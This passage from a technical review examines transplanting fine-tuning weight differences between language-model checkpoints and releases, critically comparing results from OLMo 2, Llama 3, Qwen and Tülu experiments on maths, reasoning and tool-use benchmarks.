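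The best-supported results concern models that share a starting point. As Baumann and colleagues recount, Frankle and others found in 2020 that once a network is past an early phase of training, two copies that continue training on the data in different orders end up linearly connected. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that researchers usually see linear connectivity either in this situation or after rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's. This pattern comes from experiments and has no agreed explanation. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, writes that it defies the common theoretical accounts. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), however, constructs a case where two training algorithms provably reach equally good solutions separated by a barrier.

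Papers on transplants assume more than this, because their two fine-tuning runs start from different weights and the result, θ_recipient + τ, isn't on the line between the two base models. Even if the loss is constant along that line, it can be higher beside it. For example, suppose a model has weights (x, y), the donor's base is at (0, 0), the recipient's is at (1, 0), and the task loss is −y(1 − 2x). The loss is zero everywhere on the line between the bases, so there is no barrier. But adding τ = (0, 0.2) lowers the donor's loss by 0.2 and raises the recipient's by 0.2. Linear connectivity makes it more plausible that the same weights have the same function in both models, but a successful transplant also needs the models to have similar gradients.

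Wang measured losses along such lines for real language models, using short passages from Wikipedia. There was no barrier between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models. The loss rose by about 2.7 nats (the usual unit of language-model loss) between the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats between Qwen2.5-1.5B and two models that Alibaba made by pretraining it further, one on code and one on maths. A rise of 7 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls about a thousandfold.

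These figures need some caution because Wang reports measuring loss along a path in one section of the preprint, then denies having done so in the discussion. Wang also describes blending only the transformer blocks, so part of the rise may come from combining one model's blocks with the other's vocabulary matrices. But Baumann and colleagues found a similar contrast. A long run of maths fine-tuning on SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct produced no pronounced barrier, while there were severe barriers on the lines between Qwen2.5 base models and their Coder descendants.

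Starting from the same weights is therefore not enough. Heavy further pretraining, which a new release may involve, can move a model out of the region where blending works. However, neither study tried a transplant, and Meta's chat difference worked on the Llama 2 model that Huang and colleagues had further pretrained in Chinese. The outcome presumably depends on the amount of further training and how different its data are.

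### Five checkpoints of one model

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on when transplants work. They used OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Its first stage of pretraining used general web text, and a much shorter second stage used higher-quality text and material chosen to improve science and mathematics. Lin and colleagues picked five checkpoints:

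- M1, after 300,000 steps of the first stage
- M2, after 600,000 steps
- M3, after 929,000 steps, the end of the first stage
- M4, after 6,000 steps of the second stage
- M5, after 12,000 steps, the end of the second stage

They fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints separately on the same 220,000 maths examples, subtracted its starting weights, and added each difference at full strength to the other four. In the table, τ1 is the difference learned on M1, and so on. The scores are percentages on GSM8K.

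| GSM8K | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + τ1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + τ2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + τ3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + τ4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + τ5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

M5 shows the full range of outcomes. It scores 65.5% alone and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. With the difference from M4, its near neighbour, it scores 77.1%, a lead over direct fine-tuning small enough to be chance. With the difference from M1, it scores 19.6%, so the transplant destroyed more than two-thirds of the ability it was supposed to improve. (A sentence in the paper gives 10.6% here, but two of its tables agree on 19.6%.)

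The same models also took MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| MATH500 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.6 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| + τ1 | – | 8.8 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| + τ2 | 7.6 | – | 12.6 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| + τ3 | 8.0 | 9.4 | – | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| + τ4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.8 | – | 34.2 |
| + τ5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 30.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 13.4 | 17.6 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 33.0 |

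M4 and M5 again exchange differences successfully. Every transplant lowers the scores of M1 and M2, although the paper describes them as benefiting from τ3. For M1, even direct fine-tuning doesn't help on this test. Adding τ1 to M4 raises its MATH500 score from 11.6% to 19.2% but cuts its GSM8K score from 64.5% to 27.5%, so a single test can mislead readers about whether a difference suits a recipient.

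### Closeness or strength

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. A transplant works best when the donor and recipient are close together in a linearly connected region, and stronger recipients make better use of transplants.

The columns of the GSM8K table support closeness as the explanation, at least if closeness is judged by the order of training. Each column has a single recipient, so the recipient's strength can't explain the variation within it. M5 does best with the differences from M4 and M3, its closest donors. M1 does best with the difference from M2, its closest donor, and worst with those from the much more capable M4 and M5. Donor capability might explain M5's results, since M4 and M3 are also its most capable donors, but it doesn't explain M1's. Closeness doesn't explain why M4 and M5 do slightly better with τ1 than with τ2.

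The evidence that a recipient's strength matters comes from comparing M2 with M5. M1's fine-tuning difference gives M2 23% of the gain from direct fine-tuning, while M4's gives M5 more than the full gain. But M1 and M2 are 300,000 training steps apart, and M4 and M5 only 6,000, so the strong recipient also had a much closer donor. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it has no pair of weak checkpoints equally close together.

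Closeness alone isn't enough. M3 and M4 are also 6,000 steps apart, and the distance is the same in both directions, yet τ3 raises M4's GSM8K score by 4.1 points while τ4 lowers M3's by 1.8. M4's greater strength could account for this, and so could the content of τ4. The second stage of pretraining had already raised the model's score from 24.4% to 64.5%, so fine-tuning had less to add to M4. The subtraction that produced τ4 also removed whatever the second stage had added, which was what M3 most lacked.

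The number of steps is also a poor measure of distance. M3 gets 43% of the possible gain from τ2 across 329,000 steps on the same kind of data, while M4 gets 37% from τ3 across only 6,000 steps on new data. A short period of training on new data may matter as much as a long one on more of the same. Lin and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the weights or the loss along the lines, so their statement that the successful pairs are linearly connected is an inference from the scores. They also added every difference at λ = 1. Either an unfavourable slope or overshooting could explain the collapse of M5 with τ1, and they could have found out which with a few trials at smaller coefficients.

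Another of their experiments suggests that a transplant can work across the boundary between the two stages. They added the complete post-training difference of the finished OLMo 2 Instruct to M3. GSM8K rose from 24.4% to 40.2%, although the maths difference from M5 had not helped the same checkpoint. On the instruction-following test IFEval, M3 went from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the finished model's 75.6%. At this distance between base models, instruction following seems to transfer while much of the maths skill is lost. Compatibility therefore depends on the skill and the particular difference as well as on the two base models.

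The recipient's strength clearly matters when it is very weak. The same Instruct difference did not help an apparently very early checkpoint that scored 25.0% on MMLU before the transplant, the level of random guessing. Its GSM8K score went from 2.5% to 2.0%, and its MMLU score dropped to 1.4%, probably because it stopped giving answers in a readable form.

### The lineage of Llama 3 and 3.1

If closeness matters, how Meta made Llama 3.1 could help explain why transplants between it and Llama 3 succeed. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), which uses both models, calls Llama 3.1 8B an incremental update with the same architecture and better training data. This description doesn't establish whether Meta continued training from Llama 3's weights or trained from scratch with a similar recipe.

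The transplants are good circumstantial evidence for shared weights. A transplant between independently trained networks should do nothing useful, yet at 8B the transplants delivered most of the expected gain on MATH in both directions. Anyone with the published weights could check more directly by calculating the cosine similarity of matching matrices. Wang found values above 0.99 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and between 0.53 and 0.75 for models with heavy further pretraining. Unrelated matrices should have a similarity near zero, but a value near zero wouldn't prove separate origins, because reordering a layer's neurons also brings the similarity close to zero.

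### Predicting compatibility

The theory suggests three checks before a transplant. Cosine similarity between the two base models needs no data and would detect a recipient trained from scratch. Measuring the loss along the line between the two models would detect damage that similarity does not reveal, as with Llama 3.2 1B, where the loss rose sharply even though similarity was at least 0.99. The slope g'·τ comes closest to measuring whether the transplant will work, and it requires task examples and one pass to compute the recipient's gradient. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) already uses the recipient's gradient to filter a difference before adding it.

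None of these three measures is a validated test of whether a transplant will work. Wang designed the similarity measure to save memory when several related models run on one graphics card, and didn't compare it with transplant results. One way to validate the measures would be to calculate all three for a table of results like Lin and colleagues' and check which predict the failures.

The formula that Cao and colleagues used to predict transplant scores doesn't predict which transplants will fail, because it assumes that the donor's whole gain carries over. On the OLMo 2 checkpoints, it was accurate for M5 with τ4, a compatible pair, predicting 76.7% against an actual 77.1%. For M5 with τ1, it predicted 97.4%, but the model scored 19.6%.

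Predicting whether a transplant will work is of little use to someone who already has both sets of weights, because trying it is quicker than running a loss test along a line, which needs ten or more blended models. A prediction would be more useful to a developer or assessor planning for a model that hasn't been released, but all of these checks require the new weights. At that stage, it is most useful to know whether the developer will continue training from the old weights and, if so, for how long and on what data.

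## Isolating and moving what reinforcement learning added

Developers often teach agentic skills with reinforcement learning, as the last of several post-training stages. Cao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues subtracted the pretrained base, so the differences they moved between Llama versions contained all of Meta's post-training. Someone who wants to add an agent's skill to a finished assistant has reason to leave out the earlier stages, since the assistant already has its own versions of them.

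### Subtracting the right checkpoint

Suppose a developer takes a base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training with DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), and saves the weights after each stage. The total difference is the sum of three smaller ones:

θ_RL − θ_base = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_RL − θ_DPO)

Only the last bracket contains what reinforcement learning changed. To isolate that change, one subtracts θ_DPO, the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, instead of the base.

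A hypothetical weight shows why it matters which checkpoint is subtracted. The weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.15 after DPO and 1.16 after reinforcement learning. Subtracting the base value from the final value gives 0.16, of which reinforcement learning contributed only 0.01. If the recipient is an assistant whose own post-training has already raised this weight to 1.17, adding 0.16 takes it to 1.33, well above its value in either model, while adding 0.01 takes it to 1.18.

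The method needs the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which many developers don't publish. The weight difference between that checkpoint and the final model also may not work alone, because reinforcement learning adjusted a model that already had the earlier changes.

### Stage by stage from Tülu to an older Llama

Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with a published checkpoint after each stage. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Tülu 3.1 uses GRPO for that stage. Lin and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3.1 base weights from each checkpoint and added each difference to the older Llama 3.0 8B base model. In the table, "donor" is the Tülu checkpoint, and the first row gives the two base models.

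| Stages in the difference | GSM8K: donor | GSM8K: Llama 3.0 | MATH: donor | MATH: Llama 3.0 | IFEval: donor | IFEval: Llama 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 55.6 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 76.2 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 84.1 | 81.1 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 87.9 | 85.1 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 89.9 | 85.8 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 84.1 | 82.6 |

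Lin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where adding what they call the GRPO difference raises Llama 3.0 from 55.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K. But they measured that difference from the pretrained base, so it includes the supervised and preference stages. Those two stages alone brought Llama 3.0 to 81.1%.

Comparing the third and fourth rows nevertheless isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The Llama 3.0 models in these rows differ by exactly θ_RLVR − θ_DPO, because everything else cancels, so the fourth row shows the result of transplanting the last stage onto a recipient that already has the earlier ones. This transplant adds 4.0 points on GSM8K, compared with 3.8 in the donor, but lowers the MATH score by 0.5 points, whereas the donor gained 1.0.

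Lin and colleagues did the same with the post-training of OLMo 2 7B, adding it to earlier checkpoints of that model. The next table shows how many points each post-training stage added on GSM8K, calculated from their scores. The "near" checkpoint is 7,000 steps into OLMo 2's second stage of pretraining, and the "far" one is M3, from the end of the first stage.

| Stage | Tülu 3 (donor) | Llama 3.0 | OLMo 2 (donor) | OLMo 2, near | OLMo 2, far |
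|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +19.6 | +16.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| DPO | +7.9 | +9.3 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +8.7 |
| RLVR | +3.8 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.9 | −0.2 |

The gain from reinforcement learning carried over in full to the two compatible recipients. It disappeared on M3, although the supervised and preference stages together still added 16 points. The gains from reinforcement learning are small enough for chance to matter, but the pattern suggests that this last stage relies more than the others on mathematical ability the recipient already has.

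### Reasoning vectors

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, subtracted a supervised checkpoint from the start. They took two public Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the GSM8K training problems, one by imitation and one with GRPO, and computed

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

They added v at full strength to Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size, and also tried putting "Think step by step" before each question. SciQ tests science, and BigBenchHard here means five tasks in logic, arithmetic and object tracking.

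| Test | 1.5B: Instruct | 1.5B: + v | 1.5B: + v and prompt | 7B: Instruct | 7B: + v | 7B: + v and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The headline gains at 1.5B are 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BigBenchHard, measured by comparing the unprompted Instruct model with a model that has both the vector and the prompt. With the vector alone, the gains are 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points. Zbeeb and colleagues don't report results for the Instruct model with the prompt alone, so their results don't show how much the vector contributed to the remaining gain.

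The BigBenchHard jump probably has a lot to do with answer format. A model that guessed on the three multiple-choice tasks and failed the other two would score about 11%, so the starting score of 6.7% is worse than guessing. At 7B, where the starting score is more plausible, the vector adds 0.9 points. The GSM8K scores also look low, since Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, an older model about the same size as the 7B one, scored 81% in Lin and colleagues' tests.

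Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted v from the 1.5B Instruct model. Its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%, which they treat as strong evidence that v carries reasoning ability. But many changes to a small model's weights can damage its arithmetic, so the evidence would be stronger if they had also tested a random change of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did.

It is also unclear whether v isolates reinforcement learning. In one passage the GRPO model is a further-trained version of the supervised one, and in another the two are counterparts trained on the same data. If both started from the base model, then

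v = (θ_GRPO − θ_base) − (θ_SFT − θ_base)

and adding v applies the reinforcement-learned change while also subtracting a supervised one that the recipient never had.

Zbeeb and colleagues require the donor and recipient to have the same architecture and token numbering, and prefer that they share a pretrained ancestor. Their models met all three conditions because they came from Qwen2.5 at the same size. The experiment therefore moved a late training stage between closely related models and didn't test transfer to a new base model.

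*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name "reasoning vector", but for a difference taken from s1-32B, a model that learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions rather than reinforcement learning. Oguchi and colleagues added this difference to EZO, a Japanese adaptation of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and tested the result on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Adding it at full strength raised the number of correct answers from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. s1-32B itself got 9 right in Japanese and 14 in English.

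These are large gains on a hard test, but they come from a single run, and the marking favours long answers. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that writes pages of working has more chances to mention the right one. The study is evidence that reasoning learned through supervised training can be moved, but it isn't evidence that this works for what reinforcement learning added.

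### Separating the update from an older mismatch

The cleanest separation so far is in work on models that answer questions about images. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, wanted to give such models the mathematical skill of a text-only donor. Let V be the recipient's language weights, B the checkpoint from which the donor's reinforcement learning began, and R the donor afterwards. Then

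R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

People who blend two models usually compute (1 − λ)V + λR, which equals V + λ(B − V) + λ(R − B). The term B − V is the mismatch that existed before reinforcement learning, and R − B is the reinforcement-learned update. The blend therefore also moves the recipient V towards B, which partly undoes whatever V learned about images.

For their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on text-only maths problems for 120 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The recipient was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. They changed only its attention and feed-forward matrices and chose λ = 0.05 using held-out data. The table gives accuracy on three visual maths tests.

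| Added at 5% strength | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| B − V | 74.7 | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| R − B | 76.1 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | 76.7 | 45.3 | 40.5 |
| Strongest direction of R − B | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| B − V and strongest direction of R − B | 81.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |

The older mismatch slightly hurts performance on its own. The reinforcement-learned update helps a little, answering 11 more questions correctly out of 1,000 on MathVista.

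The larger gains in the last two rows come from using only part of the update. Ji and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to each matrix of R − B, keep only the strongest piece, and scale it up to the size of the whole matrix. For example, pieces with strengths 3, 2 and 1 have a combined size of √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.74, so they scale the first piece from 3 to 3.74 and drop the other two. In the Qwen donor, the strongest piece typically accounted for 18% of the matrix's squared size, so they scaled it up by a factor of about 2.4.

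Keeping more of the update made the result worse. With the blend, MathVista accuracy fell from 81.0% with one piece per matrix to 80.3% with four, 78.3% with sixteen and 76.7% with all of them. Ten random directions of the same size averaged 74.1%, below the untouched recipient, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Across three recipients, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, the one-piece version beat the whole update in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other two recipients improved less. Idefics2, the Mistral-based one, rose from 51.8% on MathVista to 52.6% with the whole update and 54.0% with one piece.

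Two details make the result hard to accept without replication. First, when Ji and colleagues kept the strongest pieces at their original size, MathVista accuracy was 76.4% with a multiplier of 0.1 and 77.6% with 0.2. Enlarging the pieces gives most matrices an effective multiplier between 0.1 and 0.2, yet accuracy rose to 81.0%. Second, at λ = 1, the donor's weights completely replace the recipient's own attention and feed-forward weights, and the blend with the whole update drops to 61.0%. The one-piece version still scores 75.2%, slightly above the original recipient, even though the two sets of donor weights are almost equally good at text-only maths. Ji and colleagues explain neither result.

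As a control, Ji and colleagues replaced B with an earlier checkpoint. The one-piece version fell from 81.0% to 77.8%, which they take as support for isolating the stage. But the whole-update version also fell, from 76.7% to 75.6%, even though B cancels out of its formula. They may have replaced B in only one of the two brackets. The separate results for B − V and R − B are better evidence that the stages behave differently.

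### How large and how sparse the updates are

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while changing its weights only slightly. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared these weight changes with those from mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected text on subjects such as maths and code. The paper divided the size of each change by the size of the original weights.

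| Model and stage | Relative size of change | Weights that changed by 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B, mid-training | 0.175 | 90.7% |
| Granite-3.3 8B, RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 4.1% |
| Granite-3.3 8B, RL without mid-training | 0.0004 | 4.0% |
| Nemotron-H 8B, mid-training | 0.112 | 97.3% |
| Nemotron-H 8B, RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-H 8B, RL without mid-training | 0.0002 | 5.8% |

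In Granite, mid-training moved the weights about 580 times as far as reinforcement learning did. Most of the change from reinforcement learning came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps. Reinforcement learning also barely changed the model's internal representations. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two models arrange a set of inputs identically, every layer scored above 0.998 when the model before reinforcement learning was compared with the model after it.

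An update this small is also called sparse, because few weights change noticeably. But sparsity varies among agents trained with reinforcement learning. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning had changed 3.2% of the weights in a coding agent, 46.2% in a tool-using agent and 54.3% in an agent that manages long documents.

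These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones from *PRISM*. Yuan and colleagues count any change above 0.00001, so a weight that goes from 0.0200 to 0.0201 counts as changed under their rule but not under Runwal and colleagues' 1% rule. The three agents, however, were measured by the same rule and started from the same model, and the share of weights that changed still varies seventeenfold among them. The tool-using agent, which is the closest to what a transplant of agency would move, is among those with a large share of changed weights.

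### Whether a sparse update is easier to move

A small update is less likely to overshoot, but it can still point in a direction that increases the recipient model's loss.

Sparsity may also reduce interference between skills. Yuan and colleagues took the weights that only one of their three agents had changed and added those changes to the shared starting model. That agent's skill improved considerably, and the other skills hardly declined. This is useful for combining several agents on one base, but it doesn't show that the same changes would work on a different base.

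The size of a weight change is not a reliable guide to how well it fits the starting model. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed similar proportions of the same kinds of matrix with and without mid-training, and they describe the weight changes as identical. Yet Granite reached about 40% on AIME 2024 with mid-training and stayed near zero without it. Their main comparison covers the size and location of the changes but not their direction, which can differ even when the sizes match. In the same study, mid-training on two different data mixtures moved Granite's weights by similar amounts (0.177 and 0.175), but the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52.

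In one test, they came close to a transplant. They built a grid of models with varying amounts of Granite's mid-training and its reinforcement-learned difference, and tested them on 200 maths problems. Adding more of the reinforcement-learned difference consistently raised the pass rate, while removing mid-training lowered it. The difference can therefore still help a recipient that isn't exactly the checkpoint it came from. But all the recipients lay on the donor's own training path, which is an easier case than a new release.

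Ji and colleagues came closest to directly comparing kinds of update. They blended four Qwen donors into the same recipient. One donor was trained by reinforcement learning, one by supervised fine-tuning, and two by different forms of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

| Donor's training | MathVista: whole update | MathVista: strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 76.7 | 81.0 |
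| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Distillation from stored outputs | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Distillation on the model's own outputs | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The full reinforcement-learned update did no better than the others. It did better only after each matrix was reduced to one direction. Low rank and sparsity are different properties. A diagonal matrix is mostly zeros but can need as many rank-1 pieces as it has rows, while the earlier rank-1 example τ has no zeros. If Ji and colleagues' result holds up, having a few strong directions makes an update easier to move, regardless of what share of the weights it changes.

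Those directions make the update easier to store, since one direction per matrix amounts to a rank-1 adapter. Adding one enlarged direction per matrix back to the donor's own starting model gave 75.8% on MATH, compared with 76.2% for the full update and 62.0% before reinforcement learning. The skill tested was solving maths problems in text, which doesn't involve using tools or responding to their results.

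## What has been measured for tool use and multi-step agents

Agents often make dozens of tool calls in a row, but researchers who test transplants have mostly measured single calls or short sequences. In the experiments with longer tasks, the donor and recipient shared a base model.

### Tool calling on a new release

Cao and colleagues added Llama 3's instruction-tuning difference to the Llama 3.1 base model, and their evaluation included two tests of tool calling. In BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the model receives a user's request and descriptions of some functions, and must write the right call with the right arguments. API-Bank tests similar calls inside conversations. The table gives percentage scores.

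| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct (donor) | Transplant | Official Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 8B | – | 60.1 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| BFCL, 70B | – | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| API-Bank, 8B | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| API-Bank, 70B | 13.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |

In every row, the transplant scores within three points of its donor. It nearly matches Meta's official model on BFCL at 70B but trails it by 30 points on API-Bank at 8B. The MATH scores had the same pattern, and Meta's improved post-training is the likely reason in both cases.

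Cao and colleagues conclude that adding the difference gives a base model the ability to use tools, which they say models normally gain only in post-training. The API-Bank scores partly support this. The transplant doubles the 8B base model's score and raises the 70B model's from 13.3% to 82.9%. But the 70B base model scores below the 8B one, as it did on GSM8K, so much of its gain probably comes from better formatting. Their formula for predicting a transplant's score gives 60.6% at 70B, 22 points too low, which also suggests that the base scores reflect format more than skill.

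Both tests mostly check calls against known correct answers. An agent that repairs software also has to diagnose the fault, detect when a call didn't have the intended effect, and determine when the repair is finished. Later versions of BFCL include multi-turn conversations, but a single total score per test doesn't show whether a transplant does worse on the longer ones.

A limited search of research papers in October 2026 found none that transplanted fine-tuning between model releases and reported a score on SWE-bench, tau-bench (customer-service conversations in which the agent uses tools) or web tasks. Such a result may exist, because the search terms didn't include Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) and the search didn't cover company blogs or model-sharing sites. Work on adapters has mostly tested other skills. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), for example, moves adapters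 between model versions and tests them on commonsense questions, code and maths.

### A tool-use skill learned on film services

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, moved a tool-use skill separately from the rest of post-training. They were interested in models that have to keep learning new material. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new facts cheaply, but the model often uses them badly, and running reinforcement learning again for each new subject is expensive. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer, reuses one reinforcement learning run:

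1. Fine-tune a model on material from a source domain, giving θ_S,SFT.
2. Continue with reinforcement learning in the same domain, giving θ_S,RL.
3. Subtract to get the skill vector, v = θ_S,RL − θ_S,SFT.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the target domain's material, giving θ_T,SFT, and add the vector: θ_final = θ_T,SFT + λv.

Tang and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. Their vector v contains only the changes from reinforcement learning, because that stage starts from the checkpoint they subtract. They contrast v with Zbeeb and colleagues' reasoning vector, which they describe as the difference between two parallel branches.

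The tool experiment used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 APIs (interfaces through which a program requests data or actions from an online service). The source domain was the Movies category, with 111 APIs. The model saw only the names of the available APIs, so it had to remember from supervised fine-tuning what each one did and which arguments it took. The fine-tuning also taught it to write each step as a thought, an API name and the arguments for that API.

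During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini simulated the services that the model called. The model gained 0.1 points for a successful call and lost 0.1 for a failed one. It lost 0.2 for breaking the format or inventing an API. It gained 0.2 for ending the task itself and lost 0.5 if it reached the five-turn limit. GPT-4.1 then judged the whole attempt, awarding 1 point for a solution and 0.5 for a partial one.

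Tang and colleagues added the resulting vector to models they had fine-tuned on the APIs of 20 other categories, such as weather, email and finance. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. The improvement across all categories is more convincing than the result in any one, because the test has only 189 queries in total and some categories have just three. The success rate for SMS rose from 0% to 11.1%, which is one success in nine attempts over three runs. Advertising rose from 0% to 16.7%, which is 1.5 successes in nine, so a partial solution apparently counts as half a success.

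In one example, the vector may have improved how the model responds to a failed call. A user asks for download links to an Instagram post and a reel. Both models choose the right API, but the first call returns an error because the account is private. The model without the vector then calls "newapi", which doesn't exist, and two more invalid APIs until it runs out of turns. The model with the vector tries the second link, gets the same error and tells the user that the account is private.

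### Whether the skill is separate from the facts

Tang and colleagues explain their results by the angle between the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning and those from reinforcement learning. On ToolBench, the average cosine similarity between the two was −0.0020, which is almost a right angle. On two question-answering tasks, it was −0.0018 and −0.0019. Random changes to large matrices are also nearly at right angles, so the team ran a control on LooGLE, a set of long documents. Supervised changes learned from two different groups of documents had a similarity of 0.031, and reinforcement-learned changes had a similarity of 0.026.

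These controls are more than ten times as large, so the two kinds of training do seem to move weights in different directions. But a cosine of 0.026 is still nearly perpendicular, at about 88.5 degrees. If v were a general skill stored in one direction, reinforcement learning on two groups of similar documents should have produced more similar changes. This makes a single skill direction less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a general skill, because different weight changes can produce the same behaviour.

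The paper also offers a proof that weight changes at right angles don't interfere with each other's outputs, but the proof assumes that a layer's inputs are spread evenly in all directions. For example, suppose one change to a two-by-two matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 1, another has 1 and −1, and both have zeros elsewhere. They are at right angles because the products of their matching entries sum to 1 − 1 = 0. Yet for the input (1, 0), both produce the same output, (1, 0). The overlap between their outputs averages to zero over inputs in every direction, but a real layer may receive mostly inputs like (1, 0).

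Even an exact right angle suggests only that v won't disturb the new facts much. Whether v helps another model depends on the slope of that model's loss in the direction of v.

### When to add the vector

Tang and colleagues also tested the order of the steps on LooGLE, where the model memorises documents and then answers questions about them without seeing the text. The model uses no tools in this task. The scores are for the first ten test documents.

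| Method | Accuracy (%) | Reinforcement learning on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the new documents only | 32.9 | None |
| Fine-tune the reinforcement-learned donor on them | 30.3 | None |
| Add the vector first, then fine-tune | 36.5 | None |
| Fine-tune first, then add the vector | 44.6 | None |
| Fine-tune, then 25 steps of reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 33 minutes per document |
| Fine-tune, then 75 steps | 44.0 | 72 minutes per document |
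| Fine-tune, then 100 steps | 46.2 | 91 minutes per document |

Adding the vector last worked best, by eight points, and continuing to train the donor was worse than not using it at all. Supervised training on new material seems to damage what reinforcement learning added, so someone reusing an agentic weight difference would do better to add it after any other fine-tuning, and would have to add it again after any further training.

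The vector came within 1.6 points of direct reinforcement learning, which took 91 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards. However, direct training was still improving at 100 steps, so its final advantage is unknown. The comparison covers only ten documents, and the ToolBench experiments don't include an equivalent one, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain in tool use the film vector supplied.

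In the ToolBench experiment, the donor and recipient both came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and differed only by a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The experiment showed that a skill can move from one domain to another, such as from films to finance, but it did not test transfer to a new model release.

Work with longer agent tasks has the same limitation. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B, each on tasks of a different difficulty from the agent benchmark AppWorld, and merged their weight differences. The merged model completed tasks about as well as one trained on both sets together. The differences had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10, even though 65% of the weights they changed were the same. Like Yuan and colleagues' combination of coding, tool-using and memory agents, this is good evidence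 that several agentic differences can coexist on the base they came from.

### Robot control

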